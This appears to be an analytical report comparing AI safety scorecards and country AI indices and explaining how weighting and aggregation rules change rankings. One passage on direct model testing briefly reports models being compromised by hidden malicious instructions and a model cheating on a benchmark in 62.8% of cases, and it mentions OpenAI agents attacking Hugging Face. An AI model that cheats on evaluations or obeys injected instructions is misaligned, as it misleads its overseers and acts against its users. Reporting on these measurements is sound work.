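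Z.ai scored only 0.01 above Alibaba Cloud, and on the letter grades alone Alibaba would be ahead. The grade-point scale has its largest step at the bottom, with 0.7 between F and D− and 0.3 or 0.4 between other neighbouring grades. Even if all seven reviewers graded a domain, one of them changing an F to a D− would add 0.7 / (7 × 6), or about 0.017, to a company's overall score, which could have reversed the order of the two companies.

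Readers cannot check how often this happens, because the institute keeps individual grades confidential. Confidentiality may help reviewers be frank about companies they deal with. But outsiders cannot tell whether a C reflects seven similar opinions or a split between Bs and Ds, or whether one strict reviewer accounts for several of the Fs.

### Disclosure and conduct

Most of the evidence is what companies have chosen to publish. The Future of Life Institute says it cannot verify individual claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It also had to leave out some important practices. For example, no indicator covers spending on protecting models from theft, because companies rarely disclose it.

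Information Sharing openly measures disclosure, but five of its ten indicators concern whether a company has reported under a G7 process, signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, joined the 2024 Seoul commitments on AI safety, endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence for now, and answered the institute's own survey. If reviewers counted all ten equally, these five would make up 1/12 of the total, twice as much as the indicator for whether a company has a credible strategy for existential safety. The call for a prohibition is also a contested policy position, and a company with excellent safety practices could decline to endorse it.

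The survey affects other grades too, because companies use it to supply evidence on whistleblowing, outside testing and the internal use of their models. xAI had taken part before but did not submit answers for the latest edition. Its grade fell from C to D for Information Sharing and from D to F for Governance. Readers can't tell from the grades whether xAI became less careful or only gave reviewers less evidence.

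Chinese companies are especially hard to judge from voluntary documents, because binding rules on security assessments and content labelling give them less reason to publish their own commitments. The institute gave reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation to make the comparison fairer, but let them decide how much credit a company should get for obeying the law. It says Z.ai's rating largely reflects Chinese regulation.

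A single letter grade covers both how detailed a safety framework is and how strong its commitments are, so a detailed framework can earn a good grade while its commitments weaken. Anthropic's grade for Safety Frameworks rose from C+ to B− between the two latest editions, and reviewers judged its framework the most detailed of the nine companies'. But Anthropic had replaced a commitment to pause unilaterally with one that depends on what competitors do, and one reviewer wrote that this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

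Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, sees a contradiction between Anthropic's first place and press reports linking its technology to a missile strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that killed around 120 girls. Anthropic's chief executive said he did not know how the system had been used. The ranking is less surprising because the index averages its domains, so good marks for disclosure can make up for almost anything a company does in one area. If reviewers counted the nine indicators of Current Harms equally, a fall from A+ to F on military use would lower a company's overall score by 4.3/54, or 0.08 of a point, which is about a fifth of Anthropic's lead over OpenAI.

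The grades also go out of date. OpenAI ranked first in Risk Assessment based on evidence up to early June, before its agents attacked Hugging Face. Reviewers had already noted that some outside testing of OpenAI's models finished only after the models had been widely used inside the company.

Testing the models directly avoids some of these problems. Gray Swan, an AI safety company, has launched a tracker with 17 benchmarks of how models behave as autonomous agents. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon best resisted malicious instructions hidden in the material it processes, which compromised it 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks. But Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated on another benchmark in 62.8% of cases, compared with 0.8% for OpenAI's best model. A ranking of companies by model behaviour would still depend on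 the choice of models and tests. It would also reveal little about whether executives would delay an unsafe release, which the institute's governance indicators are meant to capture.

### Why other scorecards give a different order

SaferAI, a nonprofit based in France, grades only companies' written safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each criterion has a checklist and a scale from 0% to 100%. The team weighted the criteria by its own view of their importance and gave equal weight to four dimensions: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process.

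The scores run from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Five of the 12 companies also appear in the Future of Life Institute's index:

| Company | Future of Life Institute, overall | Future of Life Institute, Safety Frameworks | SaferAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B− | 34% |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | 20% |
| Meta | 1.32 | C− | 21% |
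| xAI | 0.65 | D | 16% |

Meta is slightly ahead of Google DeepMind in SaferAI's ratings but well behind it in the institute's. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta commits more firmly to modelling risks and monitoring its systems after release, while Google DeepMind relies more on wording that leaves it free to decide later. They give such wording lower scores because outsiders cannot hold a company to what it "may" do. The institute also gives credit for research, testing and disclosure outside the framework, where Google DeepMind is stronger.

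SaferAI graded the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, while the institute's reviewers graded companies on evidence from a year later. This time gap may explain part of the difference in grades, even in the Safety Frameworks column, where the institute used SaferAI's indicators but had its own panel do the grading.

SaferAI's ranking also depends on how its dimensions are weighted. OpenAI scores higher than Anthropic on identifying and analysing risks, but lower on treating them and on governance, where Anthropic leads by 49% to 35%. OpenAI would come first if the weight on governance were cut from 25% to below about 19% and the other dimensions shared the rest equally. Google DeepMind would pass Meta if risk treatment counted for more than about 34%.

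SaferAI publishes far more of its reasoning than the institute. For each of the 780 pairs of company and criterion, it gives a score, quotations, an explanation and suggestions for improvement, so a reader can dispute a single judgement and recompute the total. One researcher made the first judgement on each criterion, and two others reviewed it. SaferAI also disclosed that it helped write the framework of G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, which came third with 24%.

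The team grades companies' commitments, though some of the higher steps on its scale describe "implementation". A company can therefore score well for a promise it does not keep. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, a document describing a model and its test results, although its framework committed it to sharing such results. A company with careful internal practices but a vague framework gets a low score. A company with no framework, such as DeepSeek or Mistral, gets no score and so avoids ranking last.

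AI Lab Watch was the work of one researcher, Stein-Perlman (2025), who listed actions that companies could take to prevent an existential catastrophe from AI and weighted them by how important he judged them to be at the time. Stelling and colleagues cite his overall scores of 20% for Google DeepMind and 5% for Meta. The gap between companies is much wider than in SaferAI's ratings because he assessed more than the frameworks and concentrated on extreme risks.

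His scores also differed from the institute's because he had a different view of what matters. He gave Google DeepMind 26%, Anthropic 14% and OpenAI 0% on planning for dangerous capabilities that arrive soon. The institute's reviewers gave Anthropic and OpenAI a D+ for Existential Safety and Google DeepMind a D, but that domain also covers technical research, internal monitoring and support for outside researchers. A company with a comparatively good plan can therefore rank first on his list and third on the institute's if it does less in those other areas.

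In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, Stein-Perlman wrote that he didn't "feel great about the numbers" and saw the scorecard mostly as a collection of information. A commenter replied that the numbers were much better than nothing. Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining the site in September 2025, so its scores are now useful mainly as a record.

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), by Stanford University's research centre CRFM and colleagues at MIT and Princeton, scores 13 companies only on how much they disclose. Its 100 indicators cover matters such as training data, the model itself and its effects after release. IBM got 95, the highest score in three years, and xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14. Companies that let others download their models scored higher on average, but Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, which all do so, came in the bottom half.

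The mean score fell by 17 points to 41, but two changes in the method make the fall hard to interpret. The researchers made the criteria for several indicators stricter, so a company could lose points without disclosing any less. They also added four companies, which scored 32, 26, 14 and 14. The nine that remained from the year before averaged about 50, so roughly half of the fall comes from the change in which companies were scored. Among the six companies scored in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI dropped from first and second to fifth and sixth between 2023 and 2025, while AI21 Labs and Anthropic rose from fourth and fifth to first and second.

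Anthropic does well on several of these lists, but the lists are not independent. The institute used SaferAI's indicators, SaferAI's evidence on the frameworks, and Stein-Perlman's record of companies' safety research. An error or omission in one scheme could therefore carry over into another, so agreement between them is weaker confirmation than it looks.

### Whether companies respond to grades

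People who grade companies hope to change how they behave. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies often respond to public evaluation, particularly when their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. A rating can also show that a practice is feasible, because once one company commits to it, others have a weaker case for calling it impractical.

Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, counted it as a win for transparency that five companies answered the Future of Life Institute's survey for the winter edition. Five also answered in 2026, although the number of companies graded had grown from eight to nine. But answering a questionnaire takes little effort and improves a company's grade.

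Meta's record is more encouraging. It received an F in the first edition, as Tom's Guide's *Meta gets an F in first AI safety scorecard* reported, and now has a D+, though the two grades are not strictly comparable because the first edition had 42 indicators. Meta has since published a more detailed framework and carried out more tests, and reviewers noticed a change of attitude after its leadership changed. The new leadership and approaching legal deadlines are also plausible causes of the improvement. The institute itself links the fuller frameworks from Meta and four other companies to American and European compliance dates.

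Other evidence points the opposite way. The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) takes this as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have built a durable replacement. The top three companies' overall scores all fell slightly between the two latest editions. The share of companies that agreed to prepare reports for the Transparency Index fell from 74% to 30% in a year, although IBM and Writer, another AI company, raised their scores significantly.

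None of this evidence isolates the effect of a grade. A better test would compare changes the graders requested with similar changes they did not request, at the same companies over the same months. If companies improved equally on both, law or competition would be a more likely cause than the grades.

California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own safety framework. This gives companies a reason to keep their promises, but also to make them vaguer. A grading scheme that rewards firm language counters the incentive to be vague, but only for companies that care about their score.

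### Choosing which company to work on

A low grade shows a funder or campaigner that something is missing, but not how much good it would do to fix it. An empty cell in Franklin's gap matrix has the same limitation. Mistral has the lowest score in the institute's index. Whether it is the best target depends on how dangerous its models are, which the index does not grade, and on whether the company would listen, since reviewers found it the most dismissive of frontier risk. A small improvement at a company with more capable models could matter more, even if that company already has the best grade.

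The overall grades also help little with narrower concerns. Someone who cares only about existential safety would find six of the nine companies tied on F. A customer choosing a product has a different problem, because the scores do not certify how safely individual models perform in use, as eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out.

The entries behind the grades are more useful than the grades themselves, especially where a company lacks something that a competitor already has. SaferAI measures these gaps with a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it adopted the best existing commitment on every criterion. The peer ceiling is 51%, while the median score is 18%. The gap is widest for governance (75% against 20%) and narrowest for risk analysis (28% against 17%). It therefore seems that campaigners could ask for better governance now, while better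 risk analysis may need research first.

Google DeepMind scores 11% on governance in SaferAI's ratings. The Future of Life Institute separately recommends that the company appoint an executive risk officer, arrange independent audits and make clear who can halt a release. Stelling and colleagues found that only Anthropic had documented a post similar to an executive risk officer. A campaigner could ask Google DeepMind to create such a post and cite Anthropic's as a precedent. The post's powers would matter as much as its existence. OpenAI's leadership, for example, can overrule the company's Safety Advisory Group.

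## How weights change a ranking

Reweighting the domains left Anthropic first in the Future of Life Institute's index and changed the order only further down. In the invented example of three governance proposals, even first place depends on the weights. If importance has weight w and tractability has the rest, 1 − w, the totals are:

- A, international agreement: 9w + 3(1 − w) = 3 + 6w
- B, mandatory audits: 6w + 6.5(1 − w) = 6.5 − 0.5w
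- C, incident reporting: 2w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 7w

The audits (B) tie with the reporting scheme (C) at w = 2.5/6.5, or about 0.385, and with the agreement (A) at w = 3.5/6.5, or about 0.538. The audits rank first only between those values. Below that range the reporting scheme ranks first, and above it the agreement does. Equal weights fall inside the range, but a designer who thought importance mattered slightly more and gave it 55% would put the agreement first, by 6.3 to 6.225.

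### Where weights come from

Equal weights are the usual default. They take no effort, nobody can accuse the designer of tuning them, and in many prediction tasks they do about as well as weights fitted to data. They still depend on the designer's choices, because a subject split into three criteria gets three times the weight of a subject with one. Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues (2024) write in *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* that equal weights may also oversimplify and introduce bias. Their team at Stanford University ranks countries by AI activity and had experts set the weights instead.

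Four senior members of the team chose weights independently, and the tool uses the median value for each weight. Experts can allow for things a formula would miss, such as unreliable data. But four colleagues are a small panel, and a reader who disagrees with a weight can't tell whether it reflects the panel's values or its doubts about the data.

Analysts can also derive weights from the data. Principal component analysis finds the combination of indicators that accounts for the most variation between the options, and gives high weights to indicators that correlate with one another. Two analysts with the same data will get the same weights, which protects them from accusations of favouritism. But correlation doesn't show how much an indicator matters. If countries' records on protecting whistleblowers were unrelated to their other scores, the method would give whistleblower protection a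 low weight, however much a user cared about it. Analysts can instead use regression to find the weights that best predict a measured outcome, but AI governance rarely has one.

The analytic hierarchy process, which the American mathematician Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s, asks people to compare two criteria at a time. They answer on a scale from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely more important). Suppose a funder says that importance matters 3 times as much as tractability and 5 times as much as speed, and that tractability matters twice as much as speed. With three criteria, each weight is proportional to the cube root of the product of that criterion's comparisons, counting 1 for its comparison with itself:

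- Importance: ∛(1 × 3 × 5) = 2.47, or 65% of the total
- Tractability: ∛(1/3 × 1 × 2) = 0.87, or 23%
- Speed: ∛(1/5 × 1/2 × 1) = 0.46, or 12%

Many people find pairs easier to judge than a long list, and the method reveals inconsistent answers. Here the first and third answers imply that importance matters 3 × 2 = 6 times as much as speed, but the funder said 5. That difference is small enough to ignore. If the funder had said that speed mattered more than importance, the analyst would have had to ask again.

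The method's weakness is that it relies on questions such as "How much more important is tractability than speed?", which have no definite answer until someone specifies how much tractability and how much speed. Swing weighting avoids this problem by having people compare the gaps between the worst and best options on each criterion. It takes more of the participants' time, because they have to look at the options first and answer again if the list of options changes.

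### Why a weight needs a range

Across the three proposals, importance scores run from 2 to 9 and tractability scores from 3 to 9. Suppose a funder using swing weighting considers the gap in tractability more valuable and gives it 100 points, with 80 for the gap in importance. The weights are then 56% for tractability and 44% for importance. The funder next rescales each criterion so that the best option gets 100 and the worst gets 0. The audits rank first with a weighted score of 57.8, ahead of the reporting scheme with 55.6 and the agreement with 44.4.

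Suppose negotiations collapse and the agreement drops off the list. Importance now runs only from 2 to 6 and tractability from 6.5 to 9. After rescaling, the audits score 100 for importance and 0 for tractability, and the reporting scheme scores the reverse. If the funder keeps the old weights, the reporting scheme wins by 56 to 44, although nothing about either proposal has changed.

The old weights are wrong here because they were set for the old gaps. The funder valued seven points of importance at 80, or 11.4 per point, and six points of tractability at 100, or 16.7 per point. The remaining gaps of four points in importance and 2.5 in tractability are therefore worth 45.7 and 41.7. The correct weights are 52% for importance and 48% for tractability, and the audits still rank first.

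The Vibrancy Tool's published weights show what can happen when experts judge relevance without comparing gaps. The tool rescales every indicator so that the leading country gets 100 and the last gets 0. Multiplying each indicator's weight by the weight of its group, or "pillar", gives these shares of the total:

| Indicator | Share of total |
|---|---|
| Having a national AI strategy (yes or no) | 4.4% |
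| Median internet speed | 3.7% |
| Notable machine-learning models produced | 3.7% |
| Private investment in AI | 3.6% |

A country earns 4.4 points for having a strategy. To earn 3.7 points for notable models, it would have to match the United States, which produced 61 in 2023. China produced 15, which is worth about 0.9 points if the lowest-scoring country produced none. The four experts would probably not have chosen these weights if someone had asked them whether writing a strategy is a bigger step than going from no notable models to 61.

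One very high value can also stretch the range so far that the other countries' scores end up close together. American companies received $67.22 billion of private investment in 2023 and Chinese companies $7.76 billion, so China scores only about 12 out of 100 if the last country received almost nothing. This indicator then accounts for about 3.2 points of the American lead. It has much less effect on the gaps between the countries ranked below China, because any that received less investment than China score between 0 and about 12.

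### Leaving the weights open

When people can't agree on weights, an analyst can try many sets and report how the ranking varies. Stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis does this by computer. It draws thousands of random sets of weights, ranks the options under each one, and records how often each option takes each rank. With only two criteria no simulation is necessary, because the shares follow from the crossing points. If every value of w from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the three proposals have these results:

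| Proposal | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. International agreement | 46% | 8% | 46% |
| B. Mandatory audits | 15% | 85% | 0% |
| C. Incident reporting | 38% | 8% | 54% |

The audits won under equal weights, but they come first less often than either rival. They also never come last, so a cautious funder might still prefer them. The agreement comes first as often as it comes last, and a funder who chose it would be betting on a high weight for importance.

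A board that can't agree on an exact value for w might find it easy to agree that importance should count for at least as much as tractability. That limits w to between 0.5 and 1, which narrows the results a great deal. The agreement then ranks first in 92% of cases, the audits in 8% and the reporting scheme in none.

The percentages also depend on how the computer draws the weights. If it draws a separate number between 0 and 1 for each criterion, the two numbers are more often close together than far apart, and the audits come first in 26% of cases instead of 15%. An analyst who draws weights at random to avoid assuming anything about them is therefore still making an assumption.

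### Stated weights and actual influence

A criterion's weight doesn't determine its influence on the result by itself. Influence also depends on how widely the scores vary and whether they rise and fall with scores on other criteria. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2013), in *Ratings and rankings: voodoo or science?*, measure it with a statistic called the correlation ratio:

S = V(E(y | x)) / V(y)

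Here y is an option's total, x is its score on one criterion, V is the variance and E(y | x) is the average total among options with the same x. S is the share of the variation in totals that the criterion accounts for on its own.

When two unrelated criteria each have a weight of 50%, the one with more widely spread scores has more influence on the total. If their standard deviations (a measure of spread) are 1 and 3, they add 0.5² × 1² = 0.25 and 0.5² × 3² = 2.25 to the variance of the total, so the second criterion accounts for 90% of it. Correlation between criteria also changes their influence. For example, patents and publications might each have a weight of 25% and always move together, while an unrelated criterion has a weight of 50%. If all three have the same spread, either patents or publications alone explains 50% of the variance of the total, twice its stated weight.

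Paruolo and colleagues examined six composite indices, including the United Nations' Human Development Index and two university rankings. An indicator's stated importance was often very different from its actual influence on the index. In many cases, because the indicators were correlated, no choice of weights could have produced the influence the designers had announced.

*The Sentience Readiness Index* (Rost, 2026) shows both effects. It scores 30 countries and the European Union on how prepared they are for the possibility that AI systems might be sentient. The readiness of professions such as law and medicine has a weight of 20%, and the research environment has 15%. But scores for the professions are low almost everywhere, with a standard deviation of 5.44, compared with 15.14 for research. Multiplying each weight by the standard deviation gives 1.1 for the professions and 2.3 for research,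 so research separates the countries about twice as much despite its lower weight.

The weights hardly affect the order in this index, because places that score well in one category usually score well in the rest. When Rost switched to equal weights, the new ranking had a correlation of 0.995 with the old one, where 1 means an identical order. This doesn't make the ranking reliable, since language models produced the initial scores and these varied between runs. The Netherlands' total ranged from 30.4 to 50.3, enough to move it from 19th place to first if every other place's score stayed the same.

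The best-documented case among AI rankings is the Global AI Index, which the British news company Tortoise Media created. The 2023 edition ranked 62 countries by a weighted sum of seven criteria. Campello, Pelegrina and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating subjectivity and bias in AI development indices*, published the correlations between them. These allow a rough calculation of influence, on the assumptions that all seven criteria have the same spread and that the relationships are linear, in which case S is the squared correlation with the total:

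| Criterion | Stated weight | Estimated influence (S) |
|---|---|---|
| Research | 26% | 92% |
| Commercial ventures | 24% | 83% |
| Talent | 15% | 65% |
| Development | 14% | 81% |
| Infrastructure | 11% | 49% |
| Operating environment | 6% | 21% |
| Government strategy | 4% | 22% |

The influences add up to more than 100% because the criteria overlap. Development has just over half the weight of commercial ventures but nearly the same influence, because it is strongly correlated with both research and commercial ventures. It also has much more influence than talent, whose stated weight is slightly higher.

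Two correlated criteria double-count only if they measure the same thing. Countries with strong research also tend to have many AI companies, but a government could reasonably value both. Campello and colleagues therefore conclude too quickly that research, which received the highest weight, should have been penalized for overlapping with other criteria. The correlation is a reason to ask the designers what each criterion adds, and their answer may justify keeping the weight.

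### What moved when the weights were free

Campello and colleagues also applied acceptability analysis to the 2023 index. In one test they drew all seven weights at random. In another they also drew the weights at random but kept them in Tortoise's order, so research always counted most and government strategy least. They then ranked the countries with the Condorcet method, a voting rule that places one country above another if it scores higher under most sets of weights.

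| Place | Published index, 2023 | Random weights | Random weights in Tortoise's order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | United States | United States | United States |
| 2 | China | China | China |
| 3 | Singapore | Singapore | Singapore |
| 4 | United Kingdom | South Korea | United Kingdom |
| 5 | Canada | Germany | Israel |
| 6 | South Korea | Canada | Switzerland |
| 7 | Israel | United Kingdom | Canada |
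| 8 | Germany | Finland | Germany |
| 9 | Switzerland | Japan | South Korea |
| 10 | Finland | Netherlands | Netherlands |

The top three places are secure on this evidence, but the others are not. With random weights, the United Kingdom falls from 4th to 7th, Germany rises from 8th to 5th, and Israel and Switzerland leave the top ten. When the weights keep Tortoise's order of importance, the United Kingdom returns to 4th, and Israel and Switzerland rise above their published places. Whether Israel is 5th or outside the top ten depends on whether research and commercial ventures should count most.

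Very small changes in weights can also alter a ranking. When Campello and colleagues raised the weight of infrastructure from 0.11 to 0.12 and lowered that of the operating environment from 0.06 to 0.05, Canada and South Korea swapped places. Nobody could justify a weight to within 0.01, so the index was not a sound basis for ranking either country above the other.

The random weights used by Campello and colleagues aren't neutral. Each criterion gets a seventh of the weight on average, so government strategy rises from 4% to about 14%, and research falls from 26% to about 14%. The test therefore resembles switching to equal weights and adding noise. Campello and colleagues accept that fully random weights don't account for expert opinion, the reliability of the data or the relative importance of the criteria, and they offer the ordered version as a remedy.

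They call their rankings more robust than Tortoise's because they lie closer, on average, to the rankings under random weights. But they built their rankings from those same random draws, which nearly guarantees that result. The Condorcet method can also put an option first that ranks first under few of the weightings. In the invented example, the audits beat the agreement under 54% of weightings and the reporting scheme under 62%, so the method would put the audits first even though they rank first outright under only 15%.

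### How the country indices stand now

Portulans Institute's *The state of the art of existing AI indexes* (2025) divides AI indices into those on AI development and adoption and those on governance, ethics and democratic values. It puts Stanford's Vibrancy Tool in the first group and counts Tortoise's index among the few that cover both. However, the Vibrancy Tool includes some governance indicators. In its 2024 release, policy and governance had 11.4% of the weight and responsible AI 5.7%, compared with 28.6% for research and development. The policy indicators are whether a strategy exists, the number of AI laws and the number of times legislators mention AI, none of which measures whether a law works.

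A user interested mainly in governance would get a different ranking from the same data. Overall, the United States scored 70.06 for 2023, China 40.17 and the United Kingdom 27.21. On the sub-index for policy, governance and public engagement, the United States scored 63.14 and the United Kingdom 60.21. Belgium came third with 55.92, though it is not in the overall top ten. Fattorini and colleagues warn that slight changes in weights can significantly affect the ranks of countries in the middle and lower tiers. In the overall ranking, only about nine points separated third place from tenth.

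The tool's 2025 release has data up to 2024 and a streamlined set of indicators (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025*, 2025). *India Ranks Third Globally in Most Vibrant AI Hub* (Outlook Business) reported that India rose from fourth to third. Because the indicators also changed, the rise doesn't prove that India overtook the United Kingdom in any practical sense.

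The Global AI Index has grown since the reanalysis. According to SecurityInformed, the 2024 edition expanded from 62 countries to 83. Comland's *Global AI Index 2025* credits the sixth edition to Tortoise and the British newspaper *The Observer*. Taiwan News describes a version with 93 countries and 108 indicators, whose top ten are the United States, China, Singapore, the United Kingdom, South Korea, France, Israel, Canada, Germany and the United Arab Emirates. The findings of Campello and colleagues apply to the 2023 data, so learning how secure the new ranks are would require repeating the analysis. WITSA (2026), a technology industry association, has published a separate ranking that is also called the Global AI Index.

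Indices also disagree about the gap between the United States and China. A Chinese state institute gave the United States 78.44 and China 60.49 in its 2026 ranking of 46 countries, as reported by 刘 (2026) in *《全球人工智能创新指数报告2026》发布*. The institute's figures show the gap narrowing from 22.02 points in 2023 to 19.96 in 2024 and 17.95 in 2025. Stanford's gap was 29.89 points in 2023 and, if the scores on the website Aigazine are right, 41.65 in 2024. Points on the two indices aren't equivalent, but the gap is shrinking on one and growing on the other. Stanford's new choice of indicators may account for part of the difference.

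VietnamPlus' *Top 10 nước dẫn đầu thế giới về năng lực cạnh tranh* reports that in November 2026 the Swiss business school IMD ranked China seventh among 70 economies for competitiveness, behind countries including Singapore, the Netherlands and Denmark. More than a third of IMD's 88 criteria come from a survey of executives. Fierce Network's *The FNTV 2026 Global AI Economy Index*, an opinion piece in the trade press, ranks countries on who is building the strongest AI economy. It puts China first and leaves the United States out of the top eight. The two indices differ in what they measure and in their criteria as well as their weights, so agreeing on weights alone would not reconcile them.

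### Who should set the weights

Stanford HAI's *Global AI Vibrancy Tool* has default weights that users can change. It describes the defaults as the team's own assessment of relative importance. The tool has offered comparisons based on users' preferences since at least 2021, when *The AI Index 2021 Report* (Zhang, Mishra and colleagues, 2021) described a version with 26 countries and 22 indicators. Users can now move a slider from 0 to 10 for each pillar and indicator. Vanessa Parli, director of research at Stanford HAI, defends this approach by saying that people differ on what defines a country's standing in AI.

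Campello and colleagues prefer not to use fixed weights, because countries that feel disadvantaged can always dispute them. They also cite European Commission guidance that designers should justify weights with robust ethical, scientific or legal arguments and test how sensitive the results are. Choosing weights at random prevents designers from deliberately favouring a particular country, but it doesn't justify a funder caring equally about seven things.

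Part of the dispute arises because a single weight can reflect both how important a subject is and how good its data are. The Stanford team considered education and responsible AI relatively important, but gave them low weights because the data covered too few countries. Tortoise also reduced weights where data were incomplete. This makes a subject less influential just because it is hard to measure. The people who collected the data are best placed to decide how far to trust them, which is a technical question. But how much education matters compared with investment is a value judgement, and it belongs to whoever will answer for the decision, such as a foundation's board or a minister. Designers could base the weight on importance alone and show poor data as a wider margin of error.

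Adjustable weights make a ranking easier to challenge. A reader can find out in minutes whether a country's place survives a reasonable change in the weights, which is impossible with the confidential grades behind the company index. But most people see only the default ranking, which put India third in news reports. Sliders also let a ministry look for the weights that favour its own country. They don't prompt users to consider the gaps between countries, so a user who gives national strategies and notable models the same weight may not realise how much of one the tool is trading for the other. Changing the weights also can't add a missing criterion.

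Trying each member's weights is still a useful first step for a group that has to choose, because it may show that the disagreement doesn't affect the choice. Two board members who give importance weights of 60% and 80% would both choose the international agreement. If their weights are 30% and 60%, the first would choose the reporting scheme and the second the agreement. Averaging those weights gives 45%, which puts the audits first. That could be a sensible compromise, since both members ranked the audits second, but they should know that averaging produced a choice neither would have made alone.

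## How the rule for combining scores changes a ranking

So far, the totals for the three invented proposals have all been weighted sums. A designer could instead multiply the scores, take the lowest one or count rank positions, which can change the ranking even when the scores stay the same. The rules differ mainly in how far a high score on one criterion can make up for a low score on another.

### How much compensation each rule allows

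When scores are added with equal weights, a one-point gain on one criterion always offsets a one-point loss on another. If the international agreement's tractability fell from 3 to 2, a rise in importance from 9 to 10 would restore the total. Caperna (2023), in *Aggregation methods*, calls this "perfect (and constant) substitutability".

The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) uses two imaginary countries and four indicators to show the drawback of averaging. One country scores 21, 1, 1 and 1, and the other scores 6 on everything. Both average 6, although life in the two would be very different. The handbook also states that a sum is valid only if the trade-off between any two criteria does not depend on the scores on the others. That condition is reasonable for two kinds of cost, but it fails for the penalties and inspection powers in an audit law. A sum gives a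 large fine the same credit whether or not inspectors can discover a breach, but the fine achieves little if they can't.

Multiplication allows less compensation. Its general form is the weighted geometric mean:

V = s₁^w₁ × s₂^w₂ × … × sₙ^wₙ

With two equally weighted criteria, the geometric mean is the square root of s₁ × s₂, so it ranks options in the same order as the plain product. The effect of a change in one score depends on its percentage size rather than its size in points. If the agreement's tractability fell from 3 to 2, its importance would have to rise from 9 to 13.5 to keep the same score, which is off the scale. The handbook's uneven country gets 2.14 and the even one still gets 6. One more point on the second indicator would raise the uneven country's result by 19% and the even country's by 4%, so a government graded this way has more reason to work on its weakest subject.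 Multiplication is the right rule when the quantities being scored multiply, as when one criterion is the value of success and the other is its probability.

When scores are multiplied, a zero on any criterion makes the result zero. If an F counts as 0, a geometric mean of the Future of Life Institute's letter grades gives zero to the six of nine companies with at least one F. Meta and Mistral would tie at zero, although their published scores are 1.32 and 0.33. Anthropic (2.45), OpenAI (2.05) and Google DeepMind (1.87) would keep their order. Meta's result depends on the value assigned to its single F. It would be 0.80 if an F counted as 0.1, and 1.05 if an F counted as 0.5.

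Under the minimum rule, V = min(s₁, …, sₙ), a high score on one criterion can't make up for a low score on another. This suits cases in which the weakest part decides the outcome. A thief who wants a model's weights will choose the least protected route, so strong defences elsewhere don't help. The rule suits grants less well, because a treaty with a small chance of preventing a catastrophe can be worth funding, but its score would reflect only the small chance. The rule also makes sense only if a 4 for importance and a 4 for tractability mean the same level of merit.

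A pass mark excludes any option that scores below a set level on any criterion, however well it scores on the others. The designer can then rank the remaining options by any other rule. A pass mark makes sense for conditions such as legality, since popularity shouldn't save a bill that a court would strike down. It makes less sense for criteria that vary by degree, where a tiny difference in score can exclude an option. In the invented table, a pass mark of 5 on both criteria leaves only the audits, while a pass mark of 3 also admits the agreement.

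The Borda count uses only each option's rank on each criterion. An option gets one point for every option it beats on a criterion, and the designer adds up its points across criteria. The rule allows compensation, because a first place on one criterion can make up for a last place on another, but the size of a lead doesn't matter. According to the handbook, such a rule is unaffected by extreme values but throws away information about levels. It is a sensible choice when the scores are ordinal.

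| Option (invented scores) | Sum | Product | Minimum | Borda points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. International agreement (9, 3) | 12 | 27 | 3 | 2 |
| B. Mandatory audits (6, 6.5) | 12.5 | 39 | 6 | 2 |
| C. Incident reporting (2, 9) | 11 | 18 | 2 | 2 |

The audits rank first under the sum, the product and the minimum, but their lead over the agreement grows from 4% under the sum to 44% under the product and 100% under the minimum. The Borda count ties the audits, the agreement and the reporting scheme, because the audits place second twice and the other two each place first once and last once.

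### Why products of ratings are unreliable

Moving the starting point of a scale changed the size of one remedy's lead in the public's ratings of remedies for political manipulation. It can also change the ranking when scores are multiplied. 80,000 Hours' formula avoids this problem because its quantities, such as dollars, have a true zero.

In the survey of technical research by O'Brien and colleagues, access control has a product of 4.75 × 2.75 = 13.06. An invented area with 3.6 on both questions would get 12.96 and rank just below it. If the survey had numbered the same five answers from 0 to 4 instead of 1 to 5, access control would get 3.75 × 1.75 = 6.56 and the other area 2.6 × 2.6 = 6.76, so the order would reverse without anyone changing an answer. The algebra explains why:

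(x − 1)(y − 1) = xy − (x + y) + 1

Renumbering the ratings from 0 to 4 subtracts the sum of the two ratings from their product, which lowers the score more for the option with the higher sum. In the published results, access control ranks 44th and lifelong learning in language-model agents ranks 46th, with a score of 13.04. After renumbering, lifelong learning would score 6.81 and overtake access control.

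A scale from −2 to 2, like the one in GovAI's survey of safety practices, would distort the ranking more. Analysis of optimisation and loss landscapes came last of the 76 ranked areas, with means of 2 and 2.33. On the −2 to 2 scale, these become −1 and −0.67, and multiplying the two negative scores gives +0.67. Research on the limits of transformers, which ranked six places higher, would fall below it with −0.44, because one of its ratings is poor and the other fairly good, which makes their product negative.

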